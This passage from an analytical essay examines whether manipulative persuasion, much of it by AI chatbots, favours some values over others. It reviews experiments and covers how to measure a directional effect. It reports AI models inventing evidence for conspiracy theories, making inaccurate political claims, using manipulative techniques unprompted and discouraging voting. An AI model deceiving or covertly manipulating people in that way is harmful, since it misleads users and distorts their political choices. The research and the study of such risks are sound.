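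Covert persuasion may be easier to detect in AI systems than in people. Velez and colleagues point out that a covertly persuasive chatbot has to put its arguments in its replies, so independent auditors could look for them. Someone who misleads with true facts is harder to police, since a fact-checker will find no false statement. Some manipulation may also remain legal. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A campaign that shifted opinion by one point might decide a close election without doing significant harm to any particular voter.

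Some people also have moral objections to enforcement. If the liberty movement opposes censorship even of films that draw supporters away from it, its values keep it from either using manipulative methods or stopping others from using them. Enforcement also fails if the manipulators win office first and take control of the courts or the regulator.

A developer can do some of the enforcing by building a system that refuses to mislead. In another experiment by Costello and colleagues, four leading models were allowed to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, and on average it left people believing the theory less. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in 88% to 97%, so one developer's restraint won't stop a manipulator who can switch to another model.

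### Unequal access to persuasion

A movement's choice of available AI models and its budget for them matter whatever its values are. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI systems could beat skilled human persuaders in written conversations. The systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

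Coaching with the AI system that had beaten them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to someone from the firm that used to canvass for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

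The advantage shrank with time. After a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. A movement would probably have to keep paying for conversations to keep its gains.

If wealthy movements can buy more of these conversations, they gain influence whether they stand for order or liberty. This needn't violate the strategy-stealing assumption, as long as the same amount of money buys each side the same influence.

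The result is different when persuasion has a large fixed cost. Suppose a movement must spend 1 million to build an effective system, after which each convert costs 10. A movement with 2 million can win 100,000 converts, while one with 1.1 million can win only 10,000. The richer movement has less than twice the money but wins ten times the converts. If both could rent the system at 10 per convert instead of building it, they would win 200,000 and 110,000.

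Some evidence suggests that the fixed cost need not be high. In the 2025 experiments, a small model that anyone could download became at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o once the researchers added the system for choosing replies. Cheap tools of this kind could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their later paper, but the same tools could equally help a small group of fraudsters.

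Even if every movement had equal access to the best systems, the companies that supply them could have influence of their own by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. If the most persuasive model refuses to argue for one side, that side has to use a weaker one.

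Unequal access can therefore favour particular values, but these are whatever values rich people, governments or AI companies happen to hold. It would favour other values if the money or the companies changed hands. The advantage of being unscrupulous, by contrast, belongs to anyone willing to lie, rich or poor.

### What the converts adopt

An unscrupulous movement has both an aim and a belief about which methods are acceptable, but its campaign usually promotes only the aim. In its dishonest film, the order movement tells viewers that they need the state to protect them from burglars, who are everywhere. It doesn't tell them that lying for a good cause is acceptable, and the film would work less well if it did.

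Suppose the movement starts with 100 members who all accept lying for the cause. Its lies bring in 900 more, of whom 10% accept lying, the same proportion as in the general public. The movement now has 1,000 members who value order, but only 190 of them accept lying for it. If the members learn about the lies and vote on whether to continue them, they will probably vote to stop. So a value can spread through manipulation while the share of its holders who accept manipulation falls.

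This correction depends on the members finding out and having a say. If the original 100 keep control and choose their own successors, the lying can continue for as long as the members don't know. Members may also come to accept the lying, especially if they come to believe that the other side lies too. Carlsmith worries that competition rewards people who come to value the means of gaining power as ends in themselves. A movement that keeps promoting its best liars could come to admire cunning for its own sake, even if its founders saw lying as a regrettable necessity.

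People won over by deceit may also do little to recruit others. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with an AI system, and to say how likely they were to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After the AI had argued for the theory, willingness to post in support rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models, and even that increase could have been due to chance.

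If values behave the same way, a movement that relies on deceit has to reach most of its converts itself, while an honest one can count on its converts to persuade others. But people may have been reluctant to post only because supporting a conspiracy theory is embarrassing. They might not be embarrassed to tell their friends that the streets need more police.

The liberty movement could also drop its objection to deceiving people and make a dishonest film of its own. That might restore the balance, but if liberty's supporters valued people's freedom to make up their own minds, the movement would have kept its share by giving up part of what it stood for. A poll would again show order and liberty at 50% each, although neither movement would still object to deception.

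## What a test would have to measure

If a frightening film promoting order moves viewers 8 points towards order on a 100-point scale, and a frightening film promoting liberty moves them 6 points towards liberty, the difference may have nothing to do with fear. The arguments for order may just be better, in which case a calm film for order would also have moved viewers more than a calm film for liberty. To find out, researchers also have to test calm, honest films for both sides, and compare how much more the frightening film moves viewers than the calm one on each side.

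### Subtracting honest persuasion

Let *M*(A) be the number of points by which manipulative persuasion for value A moves people, and *H*(A) the number for honest persuasion. The directional effect of the manipulation, *D*, is then

*D* = [*M*(A) − *H*(A)] − [*M*(B) − *H*(B)]

The honest effects reflect how good each side's case is, so subtracting them from the manipulative effects leaves what the manipulation adds. The gap between the two manipulative effects equals the gap between the honest effects plus *D*.

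| Case | A, manipulative | A, honest | B, manipulative | B, honest | Raw gap | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear favours A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fear helps both equally | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear makes up for A's weaker case | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, fear adds 3 points for A and 1 for B. In the second, it adds 3 for each, so A's one-point lead comes entirely from its honest argument. In the third, fear helps A more than B, but an experiment with only the frightening films would show a tie.

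The experiment needs to assign people randomly to four groups, each of which watches a different film. Everyone then gives their opinion on a scale from 0 for liberty to 100 for order. In the first case, if people would otherwise average 50, those who see the order films average 58 after the frightening version and 55 after the calm one. Those who see the liberty films average 44 after the frightening version and 45 after the calm one. The two frightened groups together average 51, and the two calm groups average 50. So when half the public sees each side's film, switching from calm films to frightening ones moves average opinion one point towards order. That is half of *D*, because each side's film reaches only half the people. In the second case, the frightened groups and the calm groups both average 50.5.

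The baseline is a world in which both movements campaign just as much, but honestly. If the movements would otherwise have stayed silent, the films' whole effect on the balance is the raw gap, which can be measured without the calm films. *D* measures how much of that gap comes from an exploitable weakness.

### How many people the experiment needs

Sampling error is a serious problem because *D* combines four uncertain averages. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average opinion of *n* people has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 25/√*n*. The standard error of *D* is twice that, or 50/√*n*.

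*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives the usual rule for planning a study's sample size. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. To detect a *D* of 2, the standard error has to be 2/2.8, or about 0.71. That requires a √*n* of 70, which means 4,900 people in each of the four groups, or 19,600 altogether. Detecting a 2-point difference between one frightening film and one calm film would take a quarter as many people.

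Small experiments can also mislead when they find a significant effect. With about 300 people per group, the chance of detecting a *D* of 2 is only about 10%. Gelman's post shows that, at this level of power, significant estimates are on average more than three times the true effect. A journal that published only significant results would report a directional effect of around 7 points on average.

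Researchers would need fewer people if they asked for opinions before the film as well as after it. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the variation that earlier opinions don't explain has a standard deviation of 15, and 1,764 people per group are enough. The number also depends on the pattern of effects, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains with a classification of 12 types. If fear added 3 points for order and took away 3 for liberty, *D* would be 6, and about 550 people per group would be enough even without the earlier answers.

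### What a null result can show

If the experiment finds no significant directional effect, the manipulation may affect both sides equally, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

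A large enough experiment can show that *D* is within some stated margin of zero, though none can show that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points either way. They then test whether they can reject both a *D* of +2 or more and a *D* of −2 or less, each at the 5% level. If they can, they conclude that any directional effect is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for *D* lies between −2 and +2.

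Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four possible outcomes, which the table illustrates with invented results and a margin of 2.

| Estimate of *D* | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No clear effect, and any effect is within the margin |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.8 to 5.2 | Directional effect larger than the margin |
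| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Directional effect, but within the margin |

The first two experiments produced the same estimate, and neither result was statistically significant, but only the first is evidence against a directional effect of 2 points or more. Costello and colleagues report their null results in enough detail for readers to check which effects they rule out. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against conspiracy theories, the raw effects of the two conditions differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 4.0. This rules out a difference much larger than 4 points, but not one of 2.

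If *D* is zero, a test with a margin of 2 points needs about 5,350 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, according to Lakens's formula adapted to four groups. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed.

The margin therefore needs a justification. By convention, drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no such convention for values, and small advantages compound. An edge of about 0.2 percentage points per period would raise a value's share of the population from 50% to 55% in a hundred periods. If a point on the opinion scale corresponded to one percentage point of converts, a test with a margin that narrow would require more than half a million people per group. Experiments of realistic size therefore can't show that manipulation is neutral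 in the long run.

### Other explanations for a difference

Even a precise estimate of *D* could come from something other than the weakness under study, such as one side having less room to move on the scale. If viewers start at 95, an honest order film can raise them to 100, and a frightening one can't raise them any higher. Subtracting the honest effect doesn't solve this, because the limit mainly reduces the stronger film's effect. The referees in *Peer Review File*, commenting on an experiment in which AI chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, suggested leaving out people who already gave the chatbot's candidate the highest possible score. Costello and colleagues went further and admitted only people who started between 25 and 75, but the result then applies only to people without strong views.

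Even when nobody is near the limit, which effect grows more can depend on whether we measure the change in points or in proportion. If fear raises A's effect from 5 to 8 points and B's from 2 to 4, A gains more in points but B gains more in proportion. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, illustrates the problem with simulated data on a company's mentoring programme. Mentoring reduces resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among people working on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among people working remotely. The reduction in percentage points is larger on site, but mentoring prevents a larger proportion of resignations among remote workers.

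Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale that suits the question and also reporting results on other scales that readers might reasonably prefer. For values that spread by contact, odds are a sensible choice, because a constant advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every period. If fear helps A and hurts B, A has the advantage on any of these scales.

The quality of the arguments can also bias *D*. Honest persuasion is a fair comparison only if the frightening film makes the same arguments as the calm one. If the frightening order film is better written or contains more evidence, the extra effect this produces isn't due to fear. Researchers can write each pair of films from one script and change only the manipulative part. They can also set both stories in an invented town where burglary and police abuse are equally common, so that neither side has better facts. But fear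 could still make people pay closer attention, which would help whichever side had the stronger arguments.

The manipulation should also be equally strong on both sides, and the honest films should contain none. This is hard to arrange with AI systems. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques in some replies even when they hadn't told it to manipulate people. They counted these techniques with a language model, which they checked against thousands of human ratings. Researchers could compare the two sides with such counts, but equal counts wouldn't guarantee equally strong manipulation, because the frequency of the techniques didn't consistently predict how well they worked.

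A persuader may be better at arguing for one side. In the chatbot experiment, the AI made more inaccurate claims for Trump than for Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models ‘know’", even when the models are told to be truthful. Some models also refuse to mislead people for one side. If a model will make a frightening case for order but not for liberty, fear will seem to favour order.

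One remedy is to use several AI models and human writers who support each side, and to check whether *D* is similar for all of them. Costello and colleagues also dealt with refusals. They worked out whether a model that argued against a theory would have complied if told to argue for it, and compared only conversations where it would have. This kept them from comparing easy topics on one side with difficult topics on the other.

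Testing too few issues makes the result look more general than it is. A study of police searches could find that fear favours order, while a study of internet surveillance could find the opposite. Suppose the true directional effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points. An experiment on one issue then estimates the typical effect with a standard error of at least 3 points, however many people take part. Spreading the same 19,600 people over 25 randomly chosen issues reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points.

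Results may vary by country as well as by issue. Akbulut and colleagues tested three policies in each of their three countries. Across these and their other tasks, India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A result from American voters may therefore not apply elsewhere.

Supporters and opponents of a position may also differ in how easily they change their minds. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same chatbot experiment, reports that the effects were strongest when the AI supported a candidate the participant had initially opposed. If 70% of the sample already favours order, the liberty films have more opponents to win over than the order films. Researchers should recruit equal numbers from each side, assign all four films within each, and report *D* separately for the two groups. To detect a 2-point difference between the groups'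 *D*s, they would need about 78,000 people, four times as many as for *D* itself. Dividing a smaller sample can leave very small groups, such as one of only 99 people in the chatbot researchers' study of a vote on legalising psychedelics.

The films' effects may also fade. About 34% of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained after 41 days. If the effects of all four films faded at that rate, a *D* of 2 would shrink to 0.68, and detecting it would take more than 42,000 people per group. If manipulative persuasion faded faster than honest persuasion, *D* could shrink further or change sign. Researchers therefore need to choose a sample large enough for the later measurement, and perhaps show the films repeatedly, as a real campaign would.

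The later measurement is harder to make ethically, because researchers would have to leave people deceived to find out how long a deception lasts without correction. Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false claims before participants left. Using harmless invented topics avoids this problem, but the results may not apply to serious beliefs.

Finally, a change in votes can look like a change in values when only factual beliefs have changed. To tell the two apart, researchers can ask how much liberty each viewer would give up at stated levels of burglary and police abuse. If *D* is 2 for police funding and close to zero for the liberty question, the films mostly changed factual beliefs. Questions about unusual cases, such as a quarantine during an epidemic, can show whether people have adopted a principle or just a slogan.

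Measuring support for each value separately would also help. The chatbot experiment used a single scale with Harris at 0 and Trump at 100, and the referees pointed out that someone at 50 might like both candidates, dislike both or not care. Another referee doubted that a fall from 100 to 98 meant much and wanted to know how many people had crossed the midpoint.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus to support their position on a policy. These choices are better evidence of commitment than a rating on a scale, but people can still donate because they are mistaken about the facts.

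With so many possible measurements, researchers can easily find a directional effect by luck. Forty independent tests at the 5% level have an 87% chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers should therefore choose one version of *D* in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If manipulation favours some values, we should also see evidence outside experiments: those values should become more common where manipulation has suddenly become easier, and perhaps over the long run. The table separates a consistent advantage for some values from advantages that vary by issue, because both can produce an average *D* near zero if researchers carelessly combine issues.

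| Evidence | Uniform cost | Consistent advantage for value A | Advantages that vary by issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | *D* is within a narrow margin on nearly every issue | *D* favours A on most issues and lasts | *D* averages about zero but varies more between issues than chance would explain |
| Places where manipulation suddenly became cheaper | Every value system loses the same percentage of its influence, and shares follow their earlier trends | A's share rises faster than before, compared with similar places where nothing changed | Shares shift, but in different directions depending on which issues are prominent |
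| Long-run shares of values | Values that are easier to promote by manipulation do no better than others | A keeps gaining where manipulation is cheap, unless something offsets it | Values gain and lose ground as the issues change |

Researchers would use a sudden change by comparing A's gain in the affected place with its gain in a similar place. If support for order rises from 50% to 56% in a region where manipulation became cheaper and from 50% to 53% in its neighbour, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. This assumes that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, which is more plausible if it had moved in parallel for years.

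A change that affects only manipulation is hard to find. Cheaper advertising also helps honest campaigners, so a value such as order may gain support because more people hear good arguments for it. A court decision that strikes down a ban on false political advertisements would be a better case, since it removes a restriction on lying and leaves honest advertising as it was. Even then, one movement might start running false advertisements sooner than the other, and its gain could reflect fewer scruples or better organisation rather than the appeal of its message.

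Evidence from long-run shares is weaker still. A value can spread through conquest, birth rates, good arguments or luck, and historians can't observe what would have happened without the manipulation. Stable shares aren't strong evidence that a weakness harms people equally whatever their values, either. A familiar weakness may have raised a value's share centuries ago to a level where the value now gains and loses adherents at the same rate. The share would then stay the same until the weakness became easier or harder to exploit.

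### From weak persuasion to strong persuasion

All these tests involve persuasion that moves most people only a little. The worry about advanced AI is about much stronger persuasion, and the tendency to favour particular values might not grow in proportion to the strength of the persuasion.

One position's advantage over another could shrink as persuasion becomes more powerful. If a film promoting order converted 98% of its viewers and a film promoting liberty converted 97%, nearly everyone would hold the values of whichever film they saw last. The outcome would then depend much more on which side controlled the screens than on which values the films promoted.

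Stronger persuasion could reveal a difference between the two movements that weak persuasion doesn't. Weak persuasion converts only people who were already close to changing sides. If 10 out of 100 supporters of each movement are that close, weak films would convert equal numbers from both. Much stronger persuasion might convert 60 of liberty's supporters but only 30 of order's, because the rest of order's supporters are more firmly committed.

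Costello and colleagues found a hint of such a pattern in their experiments. GPT-4o without safeguards had similar average effects when arguing for and against conspiracy theories, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Equal averages therefore don't show that very large changes of mind are equally likely in both directions.

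Strong persuasion may also exploit different weaknesses in different people. A film that frightens everyone uses one common weakness, but an AI system that knew each viewer well might use fear on one, flattery on another and loneliness on a third. Even if exploiting fear favours values such as order, exploiting a mix of weaknesses might not.

Researchers can partly test this by measuring *D* at several strengths of manipulation. They could vary the length of conversations, or use persuaders with different levels of skill, such as the ordinary people, debaters and AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. If *D* were 1 when manipulation added 2 points on average, 2 when it added 4 and 4 when it added 8, a modest extrapolation would be reasonable. If *D* levelled off or changed sign, we would know not to extrapolate from the weakest films. But researchers can't ethically use persuasion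 strong enough to change people's ultimate aims permanently, so for the strongest methods they would have to rely on theory or on observing the effects when less careful people use them.

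## What two-sided persuasion studies have found

Few experiments have used the same method of persuasion for opposed positions. Most of those concern candidates, policies or factual beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about values. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent set. It includes the experiments with chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, about which referees raised several of the measurement problems discussed earlier.

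### Chatbots for rival candidates

In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), then had a short written conversation with a chatbot. Lin and colleagues chose at random which candidate the chatbot supported, and whether it discussed the policy or the personal quality that mattered most to the participant. They told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based. In 2025 they ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians before a federal election and 2,118 Poles before a presidential one.

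Press accounts of the American result disagree about which side's voters moved more. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in conversations about policy, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a larger shift among Harris voters, who moved almost 4 points, than among Trump voters, who moved about 2.3.

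The study's supplement supports Waldron's direction. After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and people who had talked to the pro-Trump one were 2.9 points further apart than their earlier preferences would predict. This figure combines the two chatbots' effects, so it can't show on its own which chatbot had more effect. But the gap was wider among people who initially favoured Trump. Chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them, so the wider gap suggests that the pro-Harris chatbot moved its opponents further than the pro-Trump chatbot did.

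The difference between the two chatbots' effects may still be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote that day, the chatbot for Harris raised her support by 2.1 percentage points and the chatbot for Trump raised his by 1.4. If we treat the two groups as independent, the difference of 0.7 points has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 2.0.

In Canada and Poland the chatbots had larger effects, and neither side's chatbots were clearly more persuasive. The table shows how many points average preference moved towards each chatbot's candidate, with 95% intervals in brackets. It includes chatbots that Lin and colleagues told not to use specific facts.

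| Chatbot's candidate | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada, left-leaning) | 4.55 (2.71 to 6.39) | 2.01 (0.15 to 3.86) |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada, right-leaning) | 5.15 (3.35 to 6.95) | 2.51 (0.98 to 4.05) |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland, left-leaning) | 5.24 (2.70 to 7.79) | 1.90 (0.07 to 3.72) |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland, right-leaning) | 5.17 (2.89 to 7.45) | 0.40 (−1.19 to 2.00) |

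Waldron and Science News both report shifts of about 10 points for these countries. This is consistent with the table's averages of about 5, because the 10-point figure covers only people who initially opposed the side being argued for.

The average effects could be similar even if one chatbot moved its opponents more than the other did. Of the Canadian participants, 938 initially supported Carney and 592 supported Poilievre, so the chatbot for Poilievre had more opponents to win over. If people who already agreed with their chatbot didn't move at all, the chatbot for Carney must have moved its opponents by nearly 12 points, and the chatbot for Poilievre by about 8. The supplement's main regression shows no clear sign of such a difference, but it couldn't rule out a small one.

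### Persuasion without facts

The chatbots that avoided facts relied more on stories, metaphors and building rapport. One compared the economy to a ship in turbulent waters and Carney to a seasoned captain. These chatbots were much less persuasive. The gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

These experiments come close to the four-group comparison needed to calculate *D*, the directional effect of manipulation. A metaphor about a captain gives the listener no claim to check, so we can treat the chatbots without facts as manipulative and those with facts as honest. When the chatbots used metaphors instead of facts, Carney gained 2.54 fewer points and Poilievre 2.64 fewer, so *D* was about 0.1 in Carney's favour. In Poland, Trzaskowski gained 3.34 fewer points and Nawrocki 4.77 fewer, so *D* was about 1.4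 in Trzaskowski's favour.

If we again treat the groups as independent, the 95% interval for *D* in Canada runs from 3.4 points in Poilievre's favour to 3.6 in Carney's. In Poland it runs from 2.8 in Nawrocki's favour to 5.6 in Trzaskowski's. Neither experiment shows that rhetoric without facts favours one side, but both results are consistent with an advantage of two or three points.

The comparison is also not a proper test of manipulation, because the chatbots without facts were polite and positive, and the study did not test fear, guilt or threats. In Canada, these chatbots were also not asked to use compelling arguments or answer the participant's concerns, so the comparison there does not isolate the effect of facts.

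The chatbots that used facts weren't fully honest either. According to the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the American participants read that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Nature Asia says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Many may have guessed this, but the introduction suggested otherwise.

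In Poland, Nawrocki's own supporters shifted 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to a chatbot that argued for Nawrocki without using facts. This looks like a backfire, and they may have found the chatbot's vague praise unconvincing. But the chatbot may not have caused the shift, because people who start near the top of a scale tend to score a little lower when asked again.

### Less accurate, but no more persuasive

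In all three countries, chatbots for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. Lin and colleagues had another AI model score the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100. The gap was 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and between 2 and 3 in Canada when the chatbots could use facts. When 12 other models answered the opening messages of 400 American participants, they too were less accurate when arguing for Trump. The gap shrank as the original conversations went on, from about 35 points in the chatbot's first message to about 9 in its last.

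The scoring model seems fairly reliable. On a set of 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. A panel with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans also tended to agree with its ratings of the chatbots. But the model marked chatbots down for one-sidedness as well as for errors, so its scores reflect both truth and balance. It gave 20 out of 100 to a passage defending Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage left out critics' objections.

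The less accurate side doesn't seem to have gained from its inaccuracy. The chatbot for Trump was, if anything, less persuasive than the chatbot for Harris. American conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about personality. Lin and colleagues also found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how much it persuaded the participant. However, they didn't vary accuracy experimentally, and what a participant wrote could have affected both the chatbot's accuracy and the participant's willingness to be persuaded.

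David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones. It then has to use bad ones, and the listener may not notice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the philosopher Adina Roskies is encouraged that evidence persuades people, but warns that they are "swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

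### Why the American gap doesn't show a weakness that favours Harris

Even if the chatbot for Harris did move its opponents further, the American experiment used only one style of persuasion, so it gives the raw gap but not *D*.

Several things besides an exploitable weakness could produce that gap. The chatbot for Harris had more accurate material, at least by the scoring model's standard. Participants had probably also heard less about Harris than about Trump, who had already been president for four years, and new information usually changes people's opinions more when they know less to begin with.

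The chatbots also had to persuade different groups of opponents, and Trump's supporters may have been more willing to change their minds. Across the experiments, chatbots persuaded people more if they trusted AI and less if they were more involved in politics. A party whose supporters trust AI could therefore lose more of them to chatbots, whatever the party stands for.

Participants also chose their own topics. Trump's supporters concentrated on a few issues, such as the economy and immigration, while Harris's supporters chose a wider range. A chatbot may have better arguments on some topics than on others.

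Lin and colleagues also told the American chatbots to discourage opponents from voting, for example by saying that one vote makes no difference. This second task may have interfered with the first, because a chatbot could praise Trump to a Harris supporter while also suggesting that the person stay home. Discouraging people from voting is closer to manipulation than listing a candidate's policies, and chatbots on both sides did it. It seems to have failed for both, since opponents' stated likelihood of voting changed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

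There was no clear gap in Canada or Poland, which also counts against a general advantage for the left. And people can come to prefer a different candidate without changing their values.

### Opposed arguments about psychedelics

An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs bears a little more directly on values, because the dispute is partly about how much freedom people should have to take risks. Lin and colleagues assigned some strong opponents of legalisation to a chatbot that argued for it, and some strong supporters to one that argued against it. The others in each group discussed with a chatbot whether cats are better than dogs. The table shows how much more people's views changed after the political conversations than after the conversations about pets. A positive number means greater support for legalisation.

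| Question | Opponents who heard the case for | Supporters who heard the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Voting yes on the ballot question | +14.8 | −5.6 |
| Legalising psychedelics | +17.2 | −5.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | +7.6 | −4.1 |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | +3.1 (not significant) | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Legalising cannabis | −1.3 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |

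If the conversations had changed how much people valued personal freedom, we would expect opinions on cannabis and synthetic drugs to move too. They didn't clearly move, which suggests that people mostly changed their beliefs about psychedelics. The shift in opinions on drugs in general is evidence against this reading, but it was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and some people may have had psychedelics in mind when they answered.

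The two sides' chatbots were about equally accurate here, but opponents moved 9 points further than supporters on the ballot question. The difference was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but not after, and Lin and colleagues then dropped a sentence speculating about its implications. The study had only 99 strong opponents, including those who talked about pets.

Even if the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The case for legalisation may be more persuasive, or opponents of legalisation may be easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each group heard only one side. Among people with moderate views, some heard the case for legalisation and others heard the case against. They ended up 22.7 points apart, but without a comparison group, there is no way to know which chatbot moved people further.

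### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories began by testing persuasion in only one direction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

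Later studies suggest that people were persuaded mainly by the evidence itself. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues described to their referees, GPT-4 became ineffective at dispelling conspiracy theories when it had to avoid facts and evidence. Waldron describes another in which a chatbot's arguments worked even when people thought they came from a human expert, so the arguments didn't depend on the authority of AI.

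In experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2026, ordinary GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing people's belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments, so all four numbers needed to calculate *D* are available. Dropping the instruction added 7.3 points to the case for the theories and 1.9 to the case against, so *D* was 5.4 points in the theories' favour.

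*D* falls to about 2.4 if we count only the conversations in which the accurate version really tried to argue for the theory. Either way, dishonesty helped the theories more than it helped their critics, as we would expect when one side has few facts to offer.

This favours false beliefs, and it helps a value system only if its supporters rely on such beliefs more than their rivals do.

### What social media feeds amplify

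A platform can favour one side without writing any posts, because its ranking determines which ones people see. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used a long-running experiment in which Twitter had kept a random group of nearly two million active accounts on a purely chronological feed. They compared the reach of politicians' posts in that group with their reach among users with ranked feeds.

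In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservative legislators' posts by 167% and that of Liberal legislators' posts by 43%. Extreme parties did not gain more than moderate ones. The data are from 2020, before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

The study couldn't show why the right gained more. Ranked feeds predict how each user will react to a post, so the advantage may come from something about users, such as a readiness to respond to anger. It may also come from the choices of the company's designers, who decide which reactions count and by how much. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

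Suppose a post promoting order gets 50 likes and 10 replies, while a post promoting liberty gets 80 likes and 4 replies. If likes and replies count equally, liberty leads by 84 to 60. If a reply counts as much as 27 likes, order leads by 320 to 188. Users react the same way in both cases, so the designers' choice of weights determines which movement the feed favours.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about users themselves in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In early 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. About 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 46% of the political posts in the ranked feed and 38% of those in the chronological feed.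 Yet users didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking had selected.

The gap between what people react to and what they say they want to see suggests an exploitable weakness. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But supporters of any cause can write angry posts, and the study did not test whether the ranking changed anyone's politics.

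Experiments that changed people's feeds have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on political attitudes.

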